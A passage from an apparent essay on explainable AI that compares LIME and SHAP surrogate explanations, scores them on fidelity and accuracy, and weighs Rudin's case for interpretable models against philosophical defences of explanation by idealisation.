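Ribeiro and colleagues were concerned with the accuracy of the black box, not of the explanation. The atheism classifier was right on 94.0% of held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. On ordinary websites about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. A second classifier, trained after people had removed many such words, scored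 lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the websites (69.0%). Held-out accuracy favored the first classifier, but most people who saw explanations of both picked the second, even though they were not experts in machine learning.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin also deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, first without explanations and then with them. Before seeing the explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

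These experiments are a strong argument for fidelity. An explanation based on the animal rather than the snow would have been more accurate, but it would have hidden the classifier's reliance on snow from the students.

### SHAP: dividing up a prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made explicit the idea that an explanation is itself a model. They define an *explanation model* as "any interpretable approximation of the original model", which builds fidelity into the definition. They showed that LIME and five other methods all use explanation models of the same form:

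g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φ_M z′_M

Each z′ is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is missing, and M is the number of features. Each φ is the *attribution* of one feature, and φ₀ is a starting value. The methods differ in how they calculate the φ's.

Lundberg and Lee's own method, SHAP, takes its attributions from game theory. In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the winnings of a team among its members. Imagine the members joining one at a time, and credit each with the change in winnings when they join. The credit depends on who joined earlier, so average it over every possible order. The result is the member's *Shapley value*. SHAP treats features as the members and the black box's prediction as the winnings. Write v(S) for the prediction when only the features in the set S are known. The attribution of feature i is then

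φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Most black boxes can't handle a missing feature, so SHAP uses the average prediction over the values that feature might have. If the average applicant's predicted risk of default is 10% and a particular applicant's is 25%, the attributions for her features must add up to the extra 15 percentage points. In practice SHAP has to approximate these averages, often by assuming that the features are independent.

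In one of Lundberg and Lee's examples, a sickness score is 0 for a patient with no symptoms, 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, and 2 for a patient with both. An explanation of the score of 2 starts from a patient with neither symptom.

| Order | Change when fever is added | Change when cough is added |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 5 − 0 = +5 | 2 − 5 = −3 |
| Cough, then fever | 2 − 5 = −3 | 5 − 0 = +5 |
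| Average | +1 | +1 |

Each symptom gets an attribution of 1, and the two add up to the score of 2.

Lundberg and Lee require an explanation's attributions, added to a baseline, to equal the black box's output for the case. They call this property *local accuracy*, a confusing name because it has nothing to do with the true outcome. They also require that a missing feature get an attribution of zero, and that a feature's attribution not fall if the black box changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. They proved that, for a given way of handling missing features, Shapley values are the only attributions that meet all three requirements. LIME's usual settings violate at least one of them.

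The proof doesn't show that people should want these three properties. For evidence that they should, Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide credit for the sickness score between the two symptoms, and found that their answers agreed with SHAP much more than with the rival methods. Agreement with intuition is a third standard, separate from fidelity and accuracy.

### One patient, two explanations

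SHAP's exact match with the prediction does not show that its attributions are good. Any set of numbers that adds up to the prediction also matches it, and the sum is exactly as accurate as the black box, even if the individual numbers make no sense. Measuring fidelity or accuracy therefore cannot separate good attributions from bad ones if only their sum is scored, and only for the case they explain.

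The explanation model can fail badly on other cases. For the patient with both symptoms, SHAP's formula is one point for fever plus one for cough. This implies that curing the cough would lower the score from 2 to 1, but the score would actually rise to 5.

LIME can give a very different answer for the same patient. Suppose it is fitted to all four combinations of symptoms, and each removed symptom cuts a combination's weight by three quarters. The best-fitting formula then starts at 5.12 and subtracts 1.4 for each symptom.

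| Patient | Sickness score | SHAP's formula | LIME's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 2 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| One symptom | 5 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Neither symptom | 0 | 0.0 | 5.1 |

SHAP gives both symptoms a positive effect on the score, and LIME gives both a negative one. SHAP divides the difference in score between this patient and a healthy one across the two symptoms, while LIME estimates how the score changes if the patient changes slightly. LIME's answer also depends on the kernel width. With equal weights for all four combinations of symptoms, it would give each symptom +1, as SHAP does. The sign turns negative only when removing a symptom reduces a combination's weight by more than two fifths.

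Lundberg and Lee showed that the same kind of weighted regression can produce Shapley values if the weights are changed. A combination with s of the M features present gets a weight of (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from M. The weight is infinite when every feature is present and when none is, so the formula must match the black box in both cases. LIME would give the case with no features very little weight, because it is the furthest from the original.

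In *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) compared six local methods, including LIME and SHAP, and found no shared definition of "local". Each method sampled different cases around the same prediction. For one person in a set of census records, LIME and SHAP gave conflicting explanations of the same black box's output, and a practitioner would have had no way to choose between them. Poyiadzi and colleagues argue that researchers proposed solutions before defining the problem.

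Still, everyone in this dispute assumed that an explanation should describe the black box. In their 2018 survey, Guidotti and colleagues called an explanation an "interface" between people and a decision maker, and said it must be an accurate proxy for the decision maker. Researchers argued about which cases to use when comparing an explanation with the black box, but few asked how well the explanation predicted the actual outcome.

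### Scoring explanations on both targets

In 2018, Sarah Tan, Rich Caruana, Giles Hooker, Paul Koch and Albert Gordo proposed evaluating global explanations as if they were models, by giving them new cases and scoring their predictions against both the black box's predictions and the actual outcomes. They later rewrote the paper and retitled it *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, now known as Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018). The experiments on five datasets below come from the first version.

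All the explanations they compared were *additive models*:

G(x) = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + h_p(x_p)

Each h is a curve that shows how the prediction changes with one feature. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. A curve can show the risk of default falling steeply as income rises to $40,000 and then leveling off. A reader can plot each curve separately, but the model can't represent the effect of a combination of features, such as a debt that matters only when income is low.

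Tan and colleagues distilled neural networks into two additive students, one with smooth curves and one with curves made from many small decision trees. Both students choose their curves to minimise the average squared gap from the network's outputs. Tan and colleagues compared them with three other ways of getting the curves:

- *Partial dependence* sets one feature to the same value in every case, averages the network's predictions, and repeats this for each value of the feature.
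- Averaged SHAP takes the SHAP attributions for a feature and averages them over all the cases that share the same value of it.
- Averaged gradients do the same with a different attribution, the feature's value multiplied by how steeply the prediction changes with it.

None of these three tries to make the sum of the curves match the network, so the students had a built-in advantage on fidelity.

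The datasets covered bicycle rentals, risk scores from an online lender, a classification task called Magic, patients with pneumonia, and credit records from FICO, a credit-scoring company. The table shows accuracy on new cases for explanations of a network with two layers of 512 units. For rentals and loan scores, the figure is the typical error (the square root of the average squared error), so lower is better. For the others, it is the AUC, the percentage chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so higher is better and guessing gives 50.

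| | Rentals (error) | Loan scores (error) | Magic (AUC) | Pneumonia (AUC) | FICO (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.38 | 1.91 | 94.06 | 82.18 | 79.37 |
| Student, trees | 0.98 | 2.35 | 90.75 | 82.24 | 79.42 |
| Student, smooth curves | 0.98 | 2.34 | 90.58 | 82.12 | 79.51 |
| Partial dependence | 1.00 | 4.31 | 82.78 | 82.15 | 79.47 |
| Averaged SHAP | 1.02 | 5.10 | 88.98 | 82.31 | 79.36 |
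| Averaged gradients | 1.25 | 6.04 | 80.95 | 81.88 | 79.28 |

The students were clearly the most accurate on loan scores and Magic. On pneumonia and FICO, all five explanations were within a third of a point of the network's accuracy, so accuracy hardly distinguishes them.

Averaging made SHAP much less accurate. Before averaging, the attributions for each case added up to predictions with an error of 0.37 on rentals and 1.99 on loan scores, about the same as the network's. SHAP attributions sum to the network's prediction by design, so this error doesn't measure whether they are good. After averaging, the errors rose to 1.02 and 5.10. A SHAP attribution for income depends on the applicant's other features, so one curve for income can't reproduce it. Tan and colleagues conclude that SHAP suits local explanations and that a global explanation should come from distillation.

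Additive models leave out interactions between features, such as the effect of the type of day on when rental demand peaks. On working days, demand peaks from 7 to 9 in the morning and from 5 to 7 in the evening, while at weekends it peaks in the middle of the day. An additive model has only one curve for the time of day and must use it for both. When Tan and colleagues let the student use pairs of features, its error fell from 0.98 to 0.60.

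They also explained a much smaller network, with a single layer of eight units. On the loan data, the two scores point in opposite directions for the tree-based students:

| Typical error on loan scores | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Student against its network (fidelity) | 1.15 | 1.74 |
| Student against the true score (accuracy) | 2.82 | 2.35 |
| Network against the true score | 2.71 | 1.91 |

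The smaller network's student is more faithful but less accurate. A simple network is easier to copy, but it has learned less that is useful for forecasting. If the lender picked whichever network had the more faithful explanation, she would get worse forecasts from both the network and its student.

Each student describes a different network, so this choice differs somewhat from the one between surrogates A and B in the example of the hundred loans. If the lender has already deployed the larger network, a more faithful account of the smaller one doesn't help her.

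For squared errors, the counterpart of the yes-or-no formula for a surrogate's accuracy is:

average (y − g)² = average (y − b)² + average (g − b)² − 2 × average (y − b)(g − b)

The last average is positive when the surrogate tends to depart from the black box towards the true value. If the departures had been unrelated to the larger network's errors, its student would have had an error of √(1.91² + 1.74²), or 2.58. The actual error was 2.35, so, assuming that all three figures refer to the same cases, the departures tended towards the true values, but not enough to make the student more accurate than the network. For that, the last term, including the factor of 2, would have to exceed the average squared gap between the student and the network.

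On the FICO data, some students beat their teachers. The larger network scored 79.37, and its students scored 79.42 and 79.51. The smaller network scored 79.08, and all five explanations of it scored higher, even averaged gradients at 79.34. Many of the FICO curves were almost straight lines, so this is the kind of task where a simple formula does well, as in Goldberg's study. But the margins were under half a point, and an additive model trained directly on the outcomes might have done just as well.

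The results for the smaller pneumonia network come closest to a choice between surrogates A and B. Averaged SHAP was the least faithful of the four explanations, with a fidelity error of 0.38, against 0.36 for averaged gradients and 0.30 for both students. Yet it predicted as well as any of them, with an AUC of 82.02, against 82.01 for the tree-based student and 81.91 for the smooth student.

Some gaps between the scores come from the measures used. On Magic, averaged gradients had a fidelity error of 35.40 for the smaller network, while the other explanations with available figures were all below 1.3. The error was so high because sixteen extreme gradients produced a few wild predictions. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it fell much less, to 84.52, compared with about 90.4 for the students. Scoring both targets with the same measure would have been fairer.

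A student could score well on both targets by learning the true patterns in the data without reproducing its teacher's peculiarities. Tan and colleagues checked for this with artificial data, for which they knew the true curves. The larger network had a typical error of 0.14 and the smaller one 0.48. The smaller network missed details of the true curves, and so did its students. The curves also helped to locate the networks' errors. Where the larger network's curves departed from the true ones, its error rose from 0.14 to 0.17, and where the smaller network's curves matched the true ones, its error fell from 0.48 to 0.42.

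In a second check, Tan and colleagues raised the recorded number of rentals by 1 unit whenever humidity was between 55 and 65, then retrained the network. The student's curve for humidity showed a bump in that range. An auditor can use the curves in the same way to look for unexpected behaviour. For 16 of the FICO features, experts expected the prediction to move in one direction as the feature increased, and 15 of the curves did. The curve for the number of months since the applicant's most recent credit account was opened moved in the opposite direction. When they varied that feature directly in the network, the prediction rose for 70% of applicants, although it should have fallen.

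The rewritten paper puts more weight on a problem that neither score solves, which is that no single additive explanation is correct when a black box uses combinations of features. Partial dependence, SHAP and distillation each divide a combination's effect among the separate curves differently. Trees and other explanations that include combinations tended to match the black box more closely, but in a user study, machine-learning practitioners made better use of the additive explanations.

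## Whether an imperfect surrogate can explain: Rudin's objection and the reply from idealisation

An additive explanation leaves out combinations of features, so it will misdescribe many black boxes on some cases. Tan and colleagues accepted this as the price of something people can read. Rudin thinks nobody should pay that price when someone's health or liberty depends on the decision. Her argument has five steps:

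1. If a surrogate matched the black box completely, nobody would need the black box.
2. So any surrogate that people use alongside a black box must differ from it somewhere.
3. People who read the surrogate's explanations can't tell which ones are wrong.
4. An explanation that may be wrong is no basis for trusting a high-stakes decision.
5. For such decisions, a readable model trained on the outcomes can usually predict as well as a black box.

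She concludes that people should use the readable model instead of the black box. The first four steps concern fidelity and the fifth concerns accuracy. She needs both, because if the readable model predicted much worse, replacing the black box would lead to more wrong decisions.

The rules that Lal and Mithal extracted from neural networks mostly support the first step. Their exact list of 182 rules for the car network could replace the network. The exact list for the income network has 12,802 rules, too many for anyone to read, so the step applies only to surrogates short enough to read. This is probably what Rudin means, since she says that a black box with a perfect explanation would have been interpretable all along.

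The third step is less secure. Rudin imagines a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. A tenth of its explanations are wrong, she argues, so nobody can trust the explanations, and therefore nobody can trust the black box. But a loan officer with access to both models can catch this kind of error by running each application through both and discarding the explanation if the answers differ. With the hundred loans, the officer would discard surrogate A's explanations for 5 applications and keep the other 95. Some surrogates, such as the trees built by Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl, also show users where they are unreliable.

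Comparing outputs doesn't show whether the surrogate gives the right reason when the two models agree, a problem Rudin also raises. Suppose a black box predicts arrests from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A surrogate could predict its outputs fairly well from race. A defendant could then be told that the black box predicted his arrest because he is black, although it never used his race. This example supports the third step much better than the 90% figure does. But it shows a failure of internal fidelity, which even a surrogate that matched every output could have. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

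The fourth step also goes too far if it means that imperfect explanations are useless. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine. She says that an interpretable model, or even an explanation of the black box, would have exposed the problem. So an explanation that isn't good enough to justify a prison sentence can still reveal a fault in the model.

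### Three rules in place of COMPAS

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the courts' secret risk score, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. She compares it with a list of rules that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
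- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests. CORELS searches for the list f that minimises

(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in f)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. In under a minute, CORELS found the list with the lowest possible total for these data. COMPAS's scores don't appear in the formula, so the list is an interpretable model and not a surrogate for COMPAS.

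A short list has practical advantages even if it's no more accurate. Court staff have to enter COMPAS's 130 items, and Rudin notes that with a 1% chance of a typing error in each, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake. If the errors are independent, the figure is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. A judge who reads the three rules can see that the current charge isn't in them.

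Rudin, however, describes COMPAS as secret but probably not complicated, since experts designed it from surveys, without a standard learning algorithm. The comparison therefore shows that a secret formula need not outperform a simple one, but it is weaker evidence about a network with millions of weights.

Two models with similar accuracy can also make different predictions about the same person. If two yes-or-no models are each right about 90% of people, they can disagree about as many as 20%, because they may be wrong about entirely different people. Replacing COMPAS with the three rules could therefore change the prediction for many defendants. For the same reason, a defendant can't learn from the rules why COMPAS gave him a high score.

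### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

Rudin calls it a "myth" that interpretable models must be less accurate. She criticises a well-known chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart has no units and is not based on data.

Her own experience was different when she worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the models, which helped them find errors in the data and correct false assumptions. A comparison on a fixed dataset would not have shown this benefit. Their most accurate models ended up using only a few meaningful features.

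She also has a theoretical reason to expect accurate interpretable models. Take the most accurate model anyone can find for a dataset, and collect every model that is nearly as good:

R(ε) = { f : error(f) ≤ error(best) + ε }

This collection is called the *Rashomon set*, after the film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A limited number of records can't single out one model as correct, so the set may contain many models that make different predictions. Rudin argues that if the set is large and varied enough, it probably contains a simple model. With Dawes's random weights, for example, many different formulas predicted about equally well.

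This is only a hypothesis, since a large Rashomon set can contain many complicated models and no simple one. Rudin only suspects that large Rashomon sets are common, because quite different algorithms often perform similarly on the same data.

The evidence supports Rudin on some problems with *tabular* data (tables of named features such as age and income). In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well as black boxes, and an additive model won one of the prizes. Tan and colleagues found something similar on FICO's credit records, where their additive student models were slightly more accurate than the networks they were trained to imitate.

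On other tabular problems, the gap in accuracy is large. In Eshbaugh's 2025 insurance experiment, even the linear model trained directly on the costs was clearly less accurate than the network. On the bicycle rentals, Tan and colleagues' additive student had more than twice the network's error. Adding terms for pairs of features removed over half of that difference. Much of the difference therefore came from a restriction that the analyst can loosen, though doing so makes the model somewhat harder to read. A student trained on a network's outputs also isn't necessarily the best readable model available.

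Poor algorithms can exaggerate the gap. Rudin complains that conventional programs build trees one test at a time and may use 200 conditions where 5 would be just as accurate. On Craven and Shavlik's protein-coding problem, TREPAN's tree was much shorter than the conventional one and slightly more accurate, which fits her complaint.

So the fifth step of the argument often holds for tabular data, but not always. A lender can easily check it by training a black box and an interpretable model and comparing their accuracy on held-out loans. Rudin suggests two laws. One would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs as well. The other, weaker law would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The weaker law would be useful even if Rudin underestimates the accuracy gap between the two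 kinds of model, because the reports would show how large it is in each case.

Her claim is much weaker for images and text. A single pixel means nothing, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. Rudin accepts that deep networks brought major gains in computer vision, and for images she offers a different kind of interpretable model, a network with an extra layer that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of its training photographs. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows it has seen. The prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities, so the comparisons the network displays are part of its calculation. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from.

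That result is impressive, but the ordinary layers underneath still determine what counts as similar, and nobody can read them. For text, no readable model performs nearly as well as the large neural networks that translate documents and answer questions. Rudin wrote that she had never encountered a high-stakes decision that needed a complete black box. Her examples came mostly from criminal justice, credit, electricity supply and medical records, where the data usually come in tables. A hospital that wants software to read X-rays may not have an equally accurate readable model.

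### Explaining with deliberate falsehoods

If the hospital keeps its black box, any readable explanation of it will be imperfect. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, argues that imperfection alone doesn't disqualify an explanation, because scientists routinely explain things with deliberate falsehoods, which philosophers call *idealisations*. Physics students, for example, learn about motion from frictionless planes, which don't exist. The London Underground map is also an idealisation, because it shows straight lines where the tunnels bend.

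Some idealisations fail. In 2021 the Dutch national health institute built a model of nitrogen pollution and, to save computing time, assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 kilometres while nitrogen from farms travels much further. The model therefore overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the assumption was later removed. A frictionless plane is just as unreal as the 5-kilometre limit, but it can still help explain, so Sullivan concludes that falsehood alone can't make an explanation bad.

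Her main example of a successful idealisation is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. The law treats the molecules as if they had no effect on one another. A more accurate equation adds correction terms for those effects:

PV = nRT × [1 + B(n/V) + C(n/V)² + …]

B and C depend on the gas and its temperature. In a thin gas n/V is small, so the corrections nearly vanish and the simple law is almost right. The false assumption does no harm there, and we also learn from it that the forces between molecules hardly affect the pressure. Compressing the gas makes the corrections grow, and physicists then switch to another equation.

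The philosopher Michael Strevens describes this practice as minimalist idealisation. A good explanation keeps the features that make a difference to the result and distorts only those that don't. On this view, a surrogate for a lender's black box may be wrong about how the box works, as long as it is right about what made the difference to the decision.

### The case for LIME as an idealised model

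Fleisher had already argued in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) that LIME's explanations can work in this way. He was answering Rudin and a group of critics led by Boris Babic, who wrote that explanations of black boxes offer only "ersatz understanding". Fleisher puts the objection in its strongest form. A surrogate computes a different function from the black box and doesn't match it perfectly, and the critics hold that an explanation with both faults probably can't give people significant understanding.

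Fleisher accepts that LIME has both faults but denies that they prevent understanding, because the gas law has both too. He holds that people understand a decision if they have information about what caused it and can use that information, for example to work out what would have happened if things had been different. Understanding comes in degrees, so a student who knows only the gas law understands something about gases, though less than a physicist does.

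He finds three benefits of scientific idealisations in LIME. The most obvious is simplicity, since anyone with enough time could work through LIME's formula with pen and paper. But a completely false formula can be simple too, so he gives simplicity alone little weight.

The second benefit is what he calls flagging. By setting the effect of molecular forces to zero, the gas law draws attention to how little they matter. Fleisher thinks LIME does the same when it greys out the parts of a photograph that didn't affect the prediction. The comparison works less well here, because a physicist knows that the zero is false and why it is there, while a loan applicant who sees no weight on her district will probably conclude that the lender's model ignored it. And if LIME is limited to ten features, the eleventh most important gets no weight, even if it matters nearly as much as the tenth.

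Finally, an idealisation can help people focus on one pattern among many. Vampire bats that have fed will share blood with bats that haven't. Biologists explain this with a game in which bats do better in the long run by returning favours. Their model assumes that there are infinitely many bats and that they reproduce asexually. Both assumptions are false, and population size and mode of reproduction both affect evolution, but a more realistic model would make the benefit of returning favours harder to see. LIME similarly considers only small changes to an application. Fleisher thinks this helps applicants, who are more likely to manage a small rise in income than a complete change in their borrowing history.

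This last defence permits more than Strevens's rule does. A minimalist idealisation may distort only things that make no real difference, but the model of the bats leaves out some that do. An applicant who learns that her debts counted against her has learned a real pattern in the lender's model. Whether the explanation can leave out her district depends on whether she wanted to know about it.

Fleisher argues that nothing in principle stops LIME from giving people understanding, but he admits that successful uses may be rare at present. He also agrees with Rudin that there is strong reason to use an interpretable model when it is about as accurate as a black box. Their disagreement therefore matters mainly where the black box is much more accurate.

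### A test for deceptive explanations

Sullivan thinks Fleisher shows that methods such as LIME aim at minimalist idealisation, but not that they achieve it. Her test begins with the purpose of the explanation. The researcher then has to say what kind of idealisation suits that purpose and why, find a rule for checking whether the surrogate succeeds, and make sure that the people who receive the explanation know what it is for and where it stops being reliable. If the surrogate fails at any stage, or if the stages don't fit together, it may deceive people.

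For minimalist idealisation she considers three rules. Here b is the black box and g the surrogate:

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Map | g(x) = b(x) for every case x |
| Elimination | Removing any of the features that g treats as irrelevant, alone or together, leaves b's decision unchanged |
| Prob | One of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold t |

Map requires 100% fidelity, and combining it with prob gives the familiar requirement that fidelity exceed some percentage. Sullivan cites a comparison in which the best method agreed with the black box on only about 85% of cases, and LIME often did worse. She thinks even 80% may be too low to show what caused a decision. But map is a harsh rule for an idealisation. The gas law would fail it too, because it is wrong at high pressure. It seems fairer to apply the rule only to the cases the surrogate is meant to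 cover, which for LIME are those close to the one it explains.

Elimination is more informative, because it checks what the surrogate implies about the features. Suppose a lender's black box rejects people with high debts if they also have either a new job or an address in a certain district. It therefore rejects an applicant who meets all three conditions. If LIME is limited to one feature, it will select her debts, because removing them always reverses the decision.

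The surrogate "reject anyone with high debts" agrees with the black box on seven of the eight possible combinations of these facts, or 87.5%. But it treats her job and district as irrelevant, though both matter. If the analyst eliminates only the new job or only the district, the box still rejects her because of the other. If he eliminates both, the box approves her loan even though her debts haven't changed. A surrogate can therefore have fairly high fidelity and still mislead the applicant about what decided her case. She may particularly want to know about the district if she thinks the lender had no right to consider it.

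Elimination has problems of its own. Most black boxes can't accept an application with a feature missing, so the analyst has to substitute another value, and the result may depend on which one he chooses. The number of combinations to remove also grows quickly. If a surrogate sets aside 20 features, there are 2²⁰ − 1, which is more than a million. A surrogate that treats every feature as relevant passes automatically, so the rule is useful only with a limit on length.

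How demanding the rule should be depends on the purpose. Sullivan suggests that a rule that usually holds may be enough for an engineer looking for faults. By that standard, LIME did well in the experiment with wolves and huskies, where it led nearly all the students to notice the snow. The rejected applicant needs more, because she wants the actual reason for her rejection, not the most probable one. She is also unlikely to know LIME's limits, whereas people who use the gas law generally know when it fails.

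Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP run a considerable risk of distorting things that matter. She points to experiments in which researchers built black boxes that hid their most important feature from both methods, and others in which tiny changes to a case changed its explanation. Her analysis is philosophical, and she wrote that she knew of no experiment that tests elimination. She defends the idea of an imperfect explanation but offers little support for today's methods, and her view of them is closer to Rudin's than the title of her paper might suggest.

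As one remedy, Sullivan considers using several imperfect explanations together. Chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds because each captures something the other misses. But there is no agreed way to combine explanations of a black box. SHAP and LIME, for instance, gave opposite accounts of the patient with a fever and a cough. Someone who knows that the two methods answer different questions can learn from both, but a patient who receives both explanations without knowing this will probably be confused. Sullivan suspects that this remedy may work only for engineers and auditors.

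### Resistance to the analogy with science

Some philosophers doubt that the success of idealisation in science carries over to surrogates. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, points out that the gas law and its more accurate rivals all describe gas, whereas a surrogate describes another model. That model was usually built to find useful correlations and need not reflect any causes or laws in the world. He therefore thinks that existing accounts of how scientific models represent things don't fit surrogates easily.

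Páez resists only part of the reply. He sharply criticises local methods such as LIME, partly because repeating the random sampling can produce a different explanation of the same prediction. But he thinks that short decision trees and rule lists that describe the whole black box can help ordinary people understand it. In his view, these models succeed if people can use them to draw conclusions about the black box, even if they don't resemble it or perform as well.

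His point about targets is not a strong objection to using surrogates to understand a black box. Sullivan already distinguishes how a surrogate represents the black box from how the black box represents the world. A black box is also easier to study than nature in one respect, because an analyst with access can query it as often as she likes.

A different disanalogy helps Rudin more. Physicists can't replace the gases they have to explain with simpler ones, but a lender chose its black box and can replace it. The gas law's success shows that people can learn from an imperfect model when they have no choice about what to explain, but it gives the lender no reason to keep a black box that needs such an explanation.

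Fleisher notes that Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter also compared surrogates with scientific models, in 2019, but concluded that most such methods probably can't provide understanding. The legal scholars Babic and Cohen (2023) call these explanations "insincere-by-design", because an algorithm produces them after the decision, and argue that they therefore often have very little value for lawmakers. Idealisation doesn't fully answer this complaint. If a bank tells an applicant that it rejected her because of her income, she is entitled to expect that her income was the reason. Fleisher agrees that such a justification has to be true.

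### What each side would score

If a lender takes Rudin's advice, the readable model makes the decisions, so fidelity no longer applies. The lender should score the model on held-out loans like any other predictor, and limit its length. Zhou proposed the same standard for rules extracted "using" a network. In the hundred-loan example, surrogate B would be the better candidate, with 94% accuracy. But the lender should also train a model of the same kind directly on the outcomes, and use whichever forecasts better.

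Accuracy becomes the right standard only once the lender has replaced the black box. As long as a court still uses COMPAS, a defendant needs to know how COMPAS used his record, and he can't learn that from the three rules from Broward County, however well they predict arrests.

Sullivan still takes the black box as the thing to explain, and asks for fidelity where the purpose requires it. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, likewise separates the immediate aim of explaining a model from the ultimate aims it serves. A loan applicant who contests her rejection needs an explanation that is right about her own case, while one who only wants advice may not need the main reason. If the model rejected her mostly because of her age, which she can't change, it's more useful to tell her which debts to pay off. Sullivan allows this if the lender makes clear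 that this is advice, not the reason for the decision.

For yes-or-no forecasts, a weighted score can express part of this idea:

weighted fidelity = (total weight of the cases where g(x) = b(x)) / (total weight of all cases)

Cases that matter for the purpose get a large weight and the rest get little or none. LIME's weights are one such choice. The score still depends only on outputs, so it can't replace a test like elimination. An analyst can also easily make a poor surrogate look good by picking the weights after seeing the results.

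Sullivan's argument doesn't make accuracy a merit in an explanation of a black box. An idealisation may depart from the black box where the departure doesn't matter, whether or not it brings the idealisation closer to the truth. Surrogate B disagrees with the lender's black box on 12 loans and is right about 8 of them. If someone wants to understand how the black box handles ordinary applications, those 8 disagreements may be harmless. If she wants to find out why the black box makes mistakes, they are the cases where she most needs the surrogate to match it.

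## Surrogates that match the outputs for different reasons

A surrogate can match its black box on every recorded case and still give people the wrong reason for a decision. This happens most easily when two features always go together in the data.

Suppose a lender's black box rejects people who live in the city's river district. In the lender's records, everyone who lives in the district applied at the branch there, and nobody else did. An analyst trains a one-rule surrogate on the black box's outputs, and the learning algorithm happens to use where people applied rather than where they live, so the surrogate rejects anyone who applied at the river district branch.

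Of 100 held-out applicants, 30 live in the district and applied at the branch, and the other 70 live and applied elsewhere. The box and the surrogate reject the same 30 people, so the surrogate's fidelity is 100% and its accuracy equals the box's. Neither score shows that the surrogate uses the wrong feature. If a loan officer relies on the surrogate and tells a rejected applicant that the branch counted against her, she may apply at another branch, and the box will reject her again.

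Later the lender lets people apply at any branch. Of the next 100 applicants, 30 live in the district, but 12 of those 30 apply at other branches. Another 5 of the 100 live in other districts and apply at the river branch. The surrogate's output differs from the black box's for these 17 people, so its fidelity is now 83%, although neither model has changed.

There is no limit to how far apart the reasons can be while the outputs match. Let x₁ be 1 for people who live in the district and x₂ be 1 for people who applied at the branch, and let the box compute x₁. As long as x₁ and x₂ are equal, the formula

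(1 + c)·x₁ − c·x₂

gives the same output as the box for any value of c. If c is 100, it adds 101 for living in the district and subtracts 100 for using the branch. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) makes the general point that explanations of a model and of its surrogate can differ by an arbitrarily large amount. A surrogate with high fidelity can also leave out a feature that the black box relies on.

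### Fidelity depends on the cases

The analyst could have exposed the difference without waiting for new applicants, by testing both models on one invented district resident at another branch. If he draws each feature separately, as TREPAN does, 9% of his cases will be district residents at the river branch and 49% will have neither feature. The two models agree only on those cases, so fidelity is 58%.

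The same surrogate therefore scores 100%, 83% or 58%, depending on which cases it is tested on. Unrealistic cases are unhelpful if the lender wants to know how well the surrogate describes decisions about real people. But the old records can't show which feature the box uses, so the lender needs the unrealistic cases to find that out.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, build the choice of cases into their definitions. One of their measures is *sufficiency*:

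sufficiency at x = probability that b(x′) = b(x), for a case x′ drawn at random from those to which the explanation of x also applies

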